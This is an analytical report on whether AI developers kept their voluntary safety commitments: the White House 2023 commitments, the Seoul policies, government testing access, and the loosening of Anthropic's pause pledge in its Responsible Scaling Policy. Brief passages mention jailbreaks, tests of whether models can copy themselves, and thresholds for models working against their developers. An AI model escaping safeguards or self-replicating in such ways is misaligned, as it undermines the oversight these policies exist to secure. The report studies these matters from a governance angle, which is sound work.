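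One indicator tests the promise to limit access to model weights. A company scores 1 if public documents show that only authorised staff who need the weights for their work can access them. Rules about access to data or code don't count. The team read each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to find what else the company had done on the subject since the start of 2023, and checked the pages it returned.

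Cohere states that only employees who need access can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got 0 because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Anthropic also got 0 because its Responsible Scaling Policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specify that they restrict access to weights. A 0 therefore means that the search found no sufficient public document, and a company that got 0 may still restrict access to its weights. Google got 1 for access controls that admit only necessary personnel, although the recorded justification doesn't mention weights either, so some of these scores were close calls.

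The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they make no models that produce images or audio. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Public reporting came next at 64%, while red-teaming averaged only 35%. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half scored zero, which is surprising because a company that offers a bounty for such reports has good reason to advertise it.

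Companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but the results section gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which appears among the eleven in one part of the paper and has full marks in another. On either figure, most companies had published almost nothing to show that they protect their weights.

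The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry association, and Amazon and Meta later joined.

These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the six Forum members are the first cohort without Inflection AI. Inflection signed early but scored 37%, below the second cohort's average, which makes it hard to attribute the high scores to early signing. Amazon, Anthropic and Google also each got two of the 30 points just for belonging to the Forum. If the other three members did too, membership accounts for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups.

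Both cohorts had over 15 months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the first did better because it had more time. They suggest that the commitments fitted the first cohort's business better. If so, the gap reflects persistent traits of the companies and is weak evidence of whether signing changes a company.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclose, and a company may do a good deal that it never publishes. Wang and colleagues largely acknowledge this limitation. Only the public reporting commitment required the companies to publish anything. Security teams have reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government.

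They reply that the companies made these promises in public and have advocated transparency, so public documents are a fair basis for judging them. The companies also control their own scores, because they decide what to publish. Since at least one company met each indicator on weight security, the others could probably say more without making their models easier to steal.

This justifies marking companies down for secrecy, but not treating a 0 as a broken promise. The objection is weakest for public reporting, because there the companies had promised to disclose. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations covering severe risks, and only five had published adversarial testing results. Even here, a 0 may not be a breach, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and the July 2023 text did not cover flagships that did not surpass the industry frontier.

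The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but a company's published description of its tests won't show whether the testers had enough time. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

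In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, criticized Microsoft and Meta for apparently not testing whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which it regards as a possible precursor. Stein-Perlman thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

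Some companies later did more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. It also describes an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which is close to the second White House commitment of 2023. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kinds of incident. OpenAI, which received full marks for information sharing from Wang and colleagues, told the Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California law now requires developers to report such incidents, so the missing policy matters less than it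 would have in 2023.

Nobody has measured what the companies would have done without signing. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but companies do that to attract customers. A good score on such an indicator shows that a company did what it promised, but not whether the promise had any effect.

### The safety policies promised at Seoul

The main Seoul undertaking is easier to check, because a company either has a published safety policy or does not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these policies called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version includes eleven of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose policy was only a draft. METR first posted the list on 8 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, but may have added names afterwards, so about eleven signatories met the deadline,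 possibly one or two fewer.

Nvidia was the twelfth signatory to publish a policy. It had signed only days before the deadline, so a short delay is understandable. METR compared twelve policies in March 2025, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve in December, with no other signatory added in those nine months.

The eight signatories without a full policy on METR's later list are in different positions:

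- **Nothing published:** 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- **IBM** summarised its existing governance practices but wrote no framework for severe risks.
- **Samsung** published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

No 2026 count covers all 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute covers seven, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the seven had a policy. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none almost 16 months after the deadline.

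Mistral's failure to carry out what it signed is the hardest to excuse. Inflection had largely stopped building frontier models, and 01.ai and MiniMax signed at the last moment. But Mistral, the leading French developer, was among the first sixteen signatories, and the deadline was a summit in Paris. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models, which may explain the failure.

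The Seoul commitments also prescribed some of the policies' contents. According to METR's December 2025 analysis, only six of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has none of the three. This count may slightly understate compliance, since a company could define its risk thresholds by something other than capabilities.

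The publication duty is nevertheless the best evidence that a joint commitment changed what companies did. In August 2024, METR compared three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, it compared twelve. The deadline fell between the two dates, and xAI published its draft at about the time of the summit. Some of these companies would probably have written a policy eventually, but the deadline very likely made them do it sooner.

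It is harder to tell how far the companies have put their policies into practice. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's status is based on its own survey answers, so it is about as reliable as any other self-assessment.

### Access for government testers

Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, several companies also promised to let government experts test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes them as agreeing to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute. To keep this promise, a company has to hand over an unreleased model and leave time for testing before launch, which takes more than publishing a document.

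Wang and colleagues found public evidence of only two of the 16 White House signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with a government by the end of 2024. Both had signed memoranda that gave the American AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and Anthropic supplied new models before and after release. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft scored 0 on this measure. Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but described no standing arrangement.

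Those zeros concern all sharing with governments, and a company could have given the British institute access without publishing the fact, so they do not prove that anyone broke the Bletchley promise. The disagreement is partly about what the promise requires of a company. It is general enough that a government could expect to test every major model before release, while a company could claim to honour it by offering access to some models on its own schedule.

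The Seoul text leaves outside assessment to each company's discretion, so a company that refused to let governments test its models could comply with Seoul while breaking the commitment it made at Bletchley.

### Accusations of broken Seoul undertakings

About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, claimed that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the Seoul promise. The claim is plainly right about Mistral, which had published no policy. Meta's case is less clear, because it had published a policy, and METR later found that the policy contained both thresholds and conditions for halting.

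xAI's case is the best documented. According to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, a press report of May 2025, The Midas Project pointed out that the company's eight-page draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". The draft also failed to explain how xAI would choose and carry out measures to reduce risk, which the Seoul commitments require. xAI had promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May. It let the date pass without any acknowledgement on its official channels.

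xAI did later replace the draft, and METR counts the result among the twelve policies. But the Future of Life Institute complains that xAI still has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. If so, xAI has written the thresholds that Seoul asked for and left out their consequence. The Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, although Seoul requires signatories to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources. xAI did not answer the Institute's survey.

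Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Institute's reviewers believe the companies with the better records, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The Institute says some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The reviewers do not call this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but it arguably is one. Signatories promised at Seoul to hold back a dangerous model, with no exception for cases where rivals carry on. A company that now allows itself that exception has a looser policy than the text it signed. Its best defence is that the signatories reserved the right to revise their approach. An outsider could prove a breach only if a company went ahead with a model it had itself placed above its threshold.

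### Poor compliance and later signatures

The scores for the White House commitments stop at the end of 2024, after the original Seoul signatures but before the EU Code, the White House Accord and the Paris Call. The table compares these scores with the signatures on those three later texts. The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but its list of indicators gives them higher scores, which the table uses.

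| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Safety policy promised at Seoul | Later signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | EU Code, Accord, Paris Call |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | EU Code, Accord, Paris Call |
| Google | 77% | Published | EU Code, Accord |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published | EU Code, Paris Call |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | EU Code |
| Meta | 67% | Published | Accord |
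| IBM | 53% | Summary of existing practices | EU Code |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published by March 2025 | Accord |
| Salesforce | 50% | Not a signatory | None |
| Palantir | 47% | Not a signatory | None |
| Cohere | 43% | Published | EU Code, Paris Call |
| Scale AI | 40% | Not a signatory | None |
| Adobe | 37% | Not a signatory | None |
| Inflection AI | 37% | Not published | None |
| Stability AI | 37% | Not a signatory | None |
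| Apple | 13% | Not a signatory | None |

Companies with higher scores signed more of the later texts. Eight of the nine that scored 50% or higher signed at least one, compared with only Cohere among the seven that scored below 50%. Among the six Forum members, the two highest scorers signed three texts each, the next two signed two each, and the last two signed one each.

These results do not establish that good compliance leads to further signing. Most of the low scorers do not build frontier models, so they had less to report in 2024 and less reason to sign in 2025 and 2026. Among the Forum members, Google's and Microsoft's scores differ by only one indicator, and Microsoft's and Amazon's by two. A company with a large policy staff will also tend to publish more documents and sign more texts, without either causing the other.

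The split is similar for the Seoul commitment to publish a policy. Nine of the twelve companies that published one signed at least one later text, while the other three, G42, Magic and Naver, signed none. Of the eight companies that did not publish a policy, only IBM and Mistral signed any later text.

Governments accepted new commitments from Mistral and xAI without requiring them to fulfil their earlier ones first. Mistral signed the EU Code after missing the Seoul deadline. It still had no published policy in June 2026, and five months later it signed the Paris Call. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished policy in May 2025, then signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and, in 2026, the Accord.

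## Did the developers' own safety policies grow stricter with each revision?

The developers' policies did not grow stricter overall. Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history, and its later versions provide for more outside checking. But in February 2026 the company gave up its general promise to stop work on a model it could not make safe enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the main parts of their policies through their revisions up to December 2025, though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have since judged that both weakened their promises to pause.

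### How a frontier safety policy works

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and most of the twelve that now exist follow the same steps. The company picks a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger requires new safeguards. Staff then test models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing, and in the stricter policies it must stop if it can't provide them.

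One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet against this threshold by checking whether novices did better with the model's help and whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. A model that reaches the threshold needs protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

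Policies differ on when safeguards are due. OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk. If a model reaches the lower one, "High", OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI needs them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The timing matters because a company's own staff use new models long before customers do, and thieves can steal an unreleased model.

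Testing is the weakest part of these policies. A company that doesn't uncover a model's full abilities may wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold, and only seven of the twelve policies address this problem. Even careful tests may be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

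### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The table draws on the policy texts and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; internal critique and outside advice | Full tests every six months instead of three; more general rules for tests and safeguards; no automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves |
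| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases | The general promise to pause without adequate safeguards; fixed lists of safeguards for future models |
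| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that the company may pause in other cases | Nothing significant |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A lower bar for how much damage a novel weapon must be able to do | A higher bar for how much the model must contribute to making it |
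| 3.4, July 2026 | Public notice of every redaction in a risk report | Unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff; a narrower threshold for AI research |

The 2024 revision, Version 2.0, followed an internal review of the first year. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the latest round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area the tests were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin. The revision then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

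Anthropic's explanation for rewriting the rule is believable, although changing a rule right after breaking it invites suspicion. The company said that testing every three months had pushed staff to test often instead of well, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. An extra week would have covered the delay. Version 2.0 also kept the central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

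Version 2.1 removed a promise that was more important than it looked. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so that it would never reach a level without rules for it. It dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, which is a fair reason. But a year later, ASL-4 and the levels above it were still largely undefined, and the company cited the difficulty of meeting them as a reason to rewrite the whole policy.

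The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. It came out in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and its only change was to reduce what those safeguards had to cover. The company no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any employee working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Anthropic may be right about the most likely danger, but a single thief could pass a stolen model to any number of people.

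### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company had committed from the start to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready in time. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 qualified this pledge in a footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The duty to pause applied unless Anthropic chose to use this exception.

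Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits the earlier promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The difference is greatest for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Under the industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own staff, its chief executive or a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of important development activity, improve the tests of its models' behaviour and its own filters, and publish reports with outside review, but it does not guarantee that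 the result will be safe.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

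That leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, the old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it decided to lower its safeguards, while the new one requires no delay. Both clauses also depend on evidence about work that rivals keep secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clauses apply.

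The company replaced the pledge with new reporting duties. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also sets public goals for its safety work, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. If it justifies a decision largely by the risks that other developers already impose, it must publish its analysis of those competitors, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

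#### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic considers the total risk from all developers and argues that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The company had expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act too. When it announced version 3.0, it said it had given up on this because the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, the American government had turned towards competitiveness, and a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It considered defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea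 because that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Some of this reasoning is persuasive. A promise that a company knows it will break is worth little. Anthropic also announced the change before it had to choose between keeping the pledge and releasing a product, and it did not quietly redefine the higher levels.

But Anthropic's main example of an impossible safeguard is weaker than it looks. The company cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls its top level of security, SL5, "currently not possible". Version 3.0 recommends only roughly SL4, one level lower, even for AI that could automate research. SL4 may well be out of reach for a single company too, but Anthropic did not show that it was.

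Critics object more generally to judging risk by what competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk group SaferAI, warned a few months before version 3.0 that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has, the rival can cite that change to justify relaxing its own further, and no policy sets a minimum. Part of Anthropic's answer is the clause requiring it to match competitors that have strong safeguards, but that clause could raise standards only once all the relevant competitors have them.

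The two sides disagree most about what would happen if one company paused alone. Anthropic assumes that rivals would carry on. A critic could reply that a company giving up revenue would be far more convincing evidence of danger than any test result, and that Anthropic abandoned the idea without trying it. Anthropic acknowledges in Version 3.0 that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen".

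In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and the current wording is that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic says this did not change the substance of the policy.

### The research threshold in November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was originally the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. After two revisions, the threshold is met either if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

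Doubling here refers to results. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the pace has doubled when they improve by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year. Version 3.4 does not count cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, because a steady pace gives less reason to expect an explosion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, included a section on risks from automated R&D, which the company let METR review with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating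 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, from her reading of the findings and the policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic's own position changed that week. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that on 2 November the company told the American financial regulator that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed an amendment announcing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

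It is unclear what the policy requires when the company has met a threshold but none of its released models has. The rules on outside review and delay refer to highly capable models, and Anthropic could argue that it does not have one yet. The delay clauses do cover a model that it will "imminently" develop, but they also require evidence about competitors. The consequences would have been clearer under version 2.2, which also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Once that threshold was met, Anthropic would have had to provide the attached safeguards, stop, or openly use the exception for careless rivals. However, version 2.2 worded the threshold differently, so Anthropic might not have considered it met.

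Outside review, the main thing Anthropic offered in exchange for the pledge, seems to have worked reasonably well. METR publicly disagreed with the company on a matter of some commercial importance, and the company moved towards METR's view five days later. The review may not have caused the move, since the earlier filing already pointed that way. Readers also cannot check all of the review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot", partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up.

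The public goals have produced results too. In February, Anthropic promised to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Better internal testing of the filters is one of the safeguards planned for the research threshold, so at least that one was ready before the company declared the threshold met. However, Anthropic set the goal itself and judged whether it had reached it.

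### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Revisions by the other developers changed details more than structure, at least until the end of 2025. METR first compared the policies in August 2024 and found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds, safeguards and conditions for halting. By December 2025, OpenAI's policy was in its second version and Google DeepMind's in its third, and both still had all nine elements that METR looks for.

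Those nine elements are a poor measure of how strict a policy is. A firm promise to halt and a vague one both count as a condition for halting, so a company could weaken every clause and still have all nine elements.

The second version of OpenAI's framework sets its thresholds at High and Critical. The original also used a "medium" level, which OpenAI assigned to o1-preview because the model could help experts plan with known biological threats. Without that level, the public gets less warning that a model is approaching High. This probably matters little in practice, because the important safeguards start at High.

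The third version of Google DeepMind's policy covers the most types of risk of these four policies. It has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions. Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it contains one of the plainest promises in any policy, that the company "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

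xAI's finished policy is an improvement on its draft of February 2025. It gives numerical thresholds, which few other developers do. It also describes them as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and it lacks conditions for halting development, a schedule for tests and a method for drawing out a model's full abilities. METR credits it with conditions for halting deployment, but given the missing procedure that the Future of Life Institute complained of, xAI may have written down a condition without deciding who would apply it.

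### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic and some other companies have duties that depend on their competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several policies measure risk relative to other developers.

Rivals can also affect a policy through the way it defines a threshold. Most thresholds concern how much a model helps an attacker beyond some baseline. If that baseline includes other companies' models, each new release by a careless competitor makes the next model look less dangerous, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The threshold then effectively rises without any company revising its policy or invoking an exception.

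Three of the developers guard against this by setting at least some of their thresholds against baselines that a competitor's release cannot affect. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for weapons of mass destruction excludes generative AI, and in its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic assumes access only to the best models of 2023.

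Meta's threshold is more vulnerable to rivals' releases because it depends on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If "uniquely" means compared with everything else on the market, a rival that releases a dangerous model first would free Meta from its promise to stop. The threshold would stay where it is if the comparison is with a world without such AI.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve policies

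Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of what the policies commit companies to. They scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They completed the study before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy.

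They also worked out the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion. It would get 54%.

| Area | Median | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation. Aircraft makers have had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI developers are trying to prevent events that have never happened. The study allows for this, and the 54% is more telling because it involves no comparison with aviation. Every clause behind that figure already appears in some developer's policy, so a company with an average score could triple it by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

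The gap between the median and the best practice is largest in governance, where the companies have the least excuse because appointing someone to be responsible for risk requires no scientific progress. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Without a risk officer or internal audit, the people who want to release a model may also be the ones who decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

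The study found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without clear justification. Many companies do not explain what they changed, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic's change log is better, although its entry for version 3.0, the biggest revision, is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement.

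Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" cause a similar problem. Most companies attach them to important steps like a pause, often without saying who makes the final decision. Such wording can also help protect a developer legally, now that California can fine developers for breaking their own policies.

Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A developer can tighten its policy without hiring anyone to carry it out, or cut a clause and keep the practice. Their scores also mainly record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% are therefore scores for their written policies, and the difference in how safely the companies work could be larger or smaller.

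### Learning or retreat

The companies may be learning from experience and replacing promises that do not work. Or they may be making promises that don't yet constrain them and withdrawing them when they start to. If companies are learning, changes should follow problems in practice, and the new rule should serve the old one's purpose at least as well. If they are retreating, they should mostly loosen the promises that are about to constrain them.

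The 2024 revision looks like learning, as does Anthropic's handling of its ASL-3 safeguards, which is the best evidence against a general retreat. The company promised these safeguards in 2023, when no model needed them. In 2025 it built new filters and put them into use without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It narrowed the security requirement that same month, but it kept most of its promise once the promise took effect.

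Anthropic says, however, that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost and that the higher levels might be different. It gave up the pledge at those higher levels. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the first of its two research thresholds, and two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy. Crossing the first threshold would only have required a written case on the risk of misaligned models, so that threshold probably did not force the change. But Anthropic says openly in the announcement that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

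The two explanations are hard to separate here, because people usually discover that a promise is unworkable when they have to carry it out. Comparing what the company could lose under the old and new versions is more useful. The new reports, goals and reviews take up staff time and can embarrass Anthropic in public. The old pledge could have stopped it from training or selling its best model, unless a careless rival gave it grounds for an exception. Version 3.0 is more demanding than version 2.2 on outside checking, but it is a retreat on consequences and on what the company could lose, even if Anthropic is right that the pledge had become unrealistic.

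Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 is consistent with either account. A company trying to avoid its own rules would be unlikely to tell investors that it had met its most serious threshold, particularly after revising the definition twice in the same year. But by then, meeting the threshold did not in itself require the company to stop if its safeguards fell short, so admitting it probably had less serious consequences than it would have had under version 2.2.

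## Does adopting one voluntary framework lead a firm to adopt the next?

A company's persistent traits could lead it to sign every framework even if no signature affected the next, so repeat signatures alone don't show that adopting one framework leads a firm to adopt another. Studies of environmental programmes give some evidence that joining a programme changes what firms do afterwards, but better evidence that the firms that joined were already different.

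### How persistent traits produce repeat signatures

In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half are keen and sign each framework with probability 0.9, while the other half are reluctant and sign each with probability 0.3. Signing the first framework does not affect whether a firm signs the second.

| Group | Keen firms | Reluctant firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the first framework | 90 | 30 | 120 |
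| Signed the first and the second | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Did not sign the first framework | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Signed only the second | 9 | 21 | 30 |

Of the 120 firms that signed the first framework, 90 (75%) sign the second, compared with 30 (37.5%) of the 80 that did not sign the first. Past signatories are twice as likely to sign the second framework, although signing the first did not cause the difference.

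The first framework only sorted the firms. Three quarters of its signatories are keen, compared with one eighth of the non-signatories. In probabilities, the calculation is:

- Past signatories: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75
- Past non-signatories: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375

A government that had skipped the first framework would have lost nothing, because the second would still get 120 signatures.

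The pattern also holds if the second framework is stricter. If keen firms sign it with probability 0.6 and reluctant firms with probability 0.1, then 47.5% of the first framework's signatories sign it, compared with about 16% of other firms. Someone who saw only those percentages might well conclude that signing the easier framework had prepared firms for the stricter one.

Nine of the ten Seoul signatories that had earlier signed the White House commitments went on to sign a later text, compared with two of the other ten. This gap is wider than the one in the previous example, but firms' traits alone could produce it. If half the firms had a 95% chance of signing any given text and the other half had a 5% chance, about 90% of past signatories would sign the next one, compared with about 10% of the others.

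### Early and late joiners

Firms that join a programme at the start often have different motives from those that join later. Moon (2008), in *Corporate Environmental Behaviors in Voluntary Programs*, studied Green Lights, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for energy-efficient lighting. Firms that joined in 1993 and 1994 were more likely to want a green reputation that would help them compete, while those that joined in 1995 and 1996 were more interested in good relations with regulators and less pressure from them.

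In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied what early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge Program did after signing. The program was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gases. Each utility that joined set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time. Companies also set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

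The sample covered 133 utilities, of which 61 joined at the official launch in March 1995, 21 joined later and 51 never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first used each utility's characteristics to predict whether it would join early, join late or stay out. They then tested whether the predicted choice was associated with a larger fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

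Participants as a whole cut emissions no more than non-participants, but early joiners did cut them more. The model predicts that a utility with average 1995 emissions of 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour would reach 0.418 tons by 2000 if it joined early. This is a cut of about 7.5% of the starting level per year, compared with 2.5% for all participants together.

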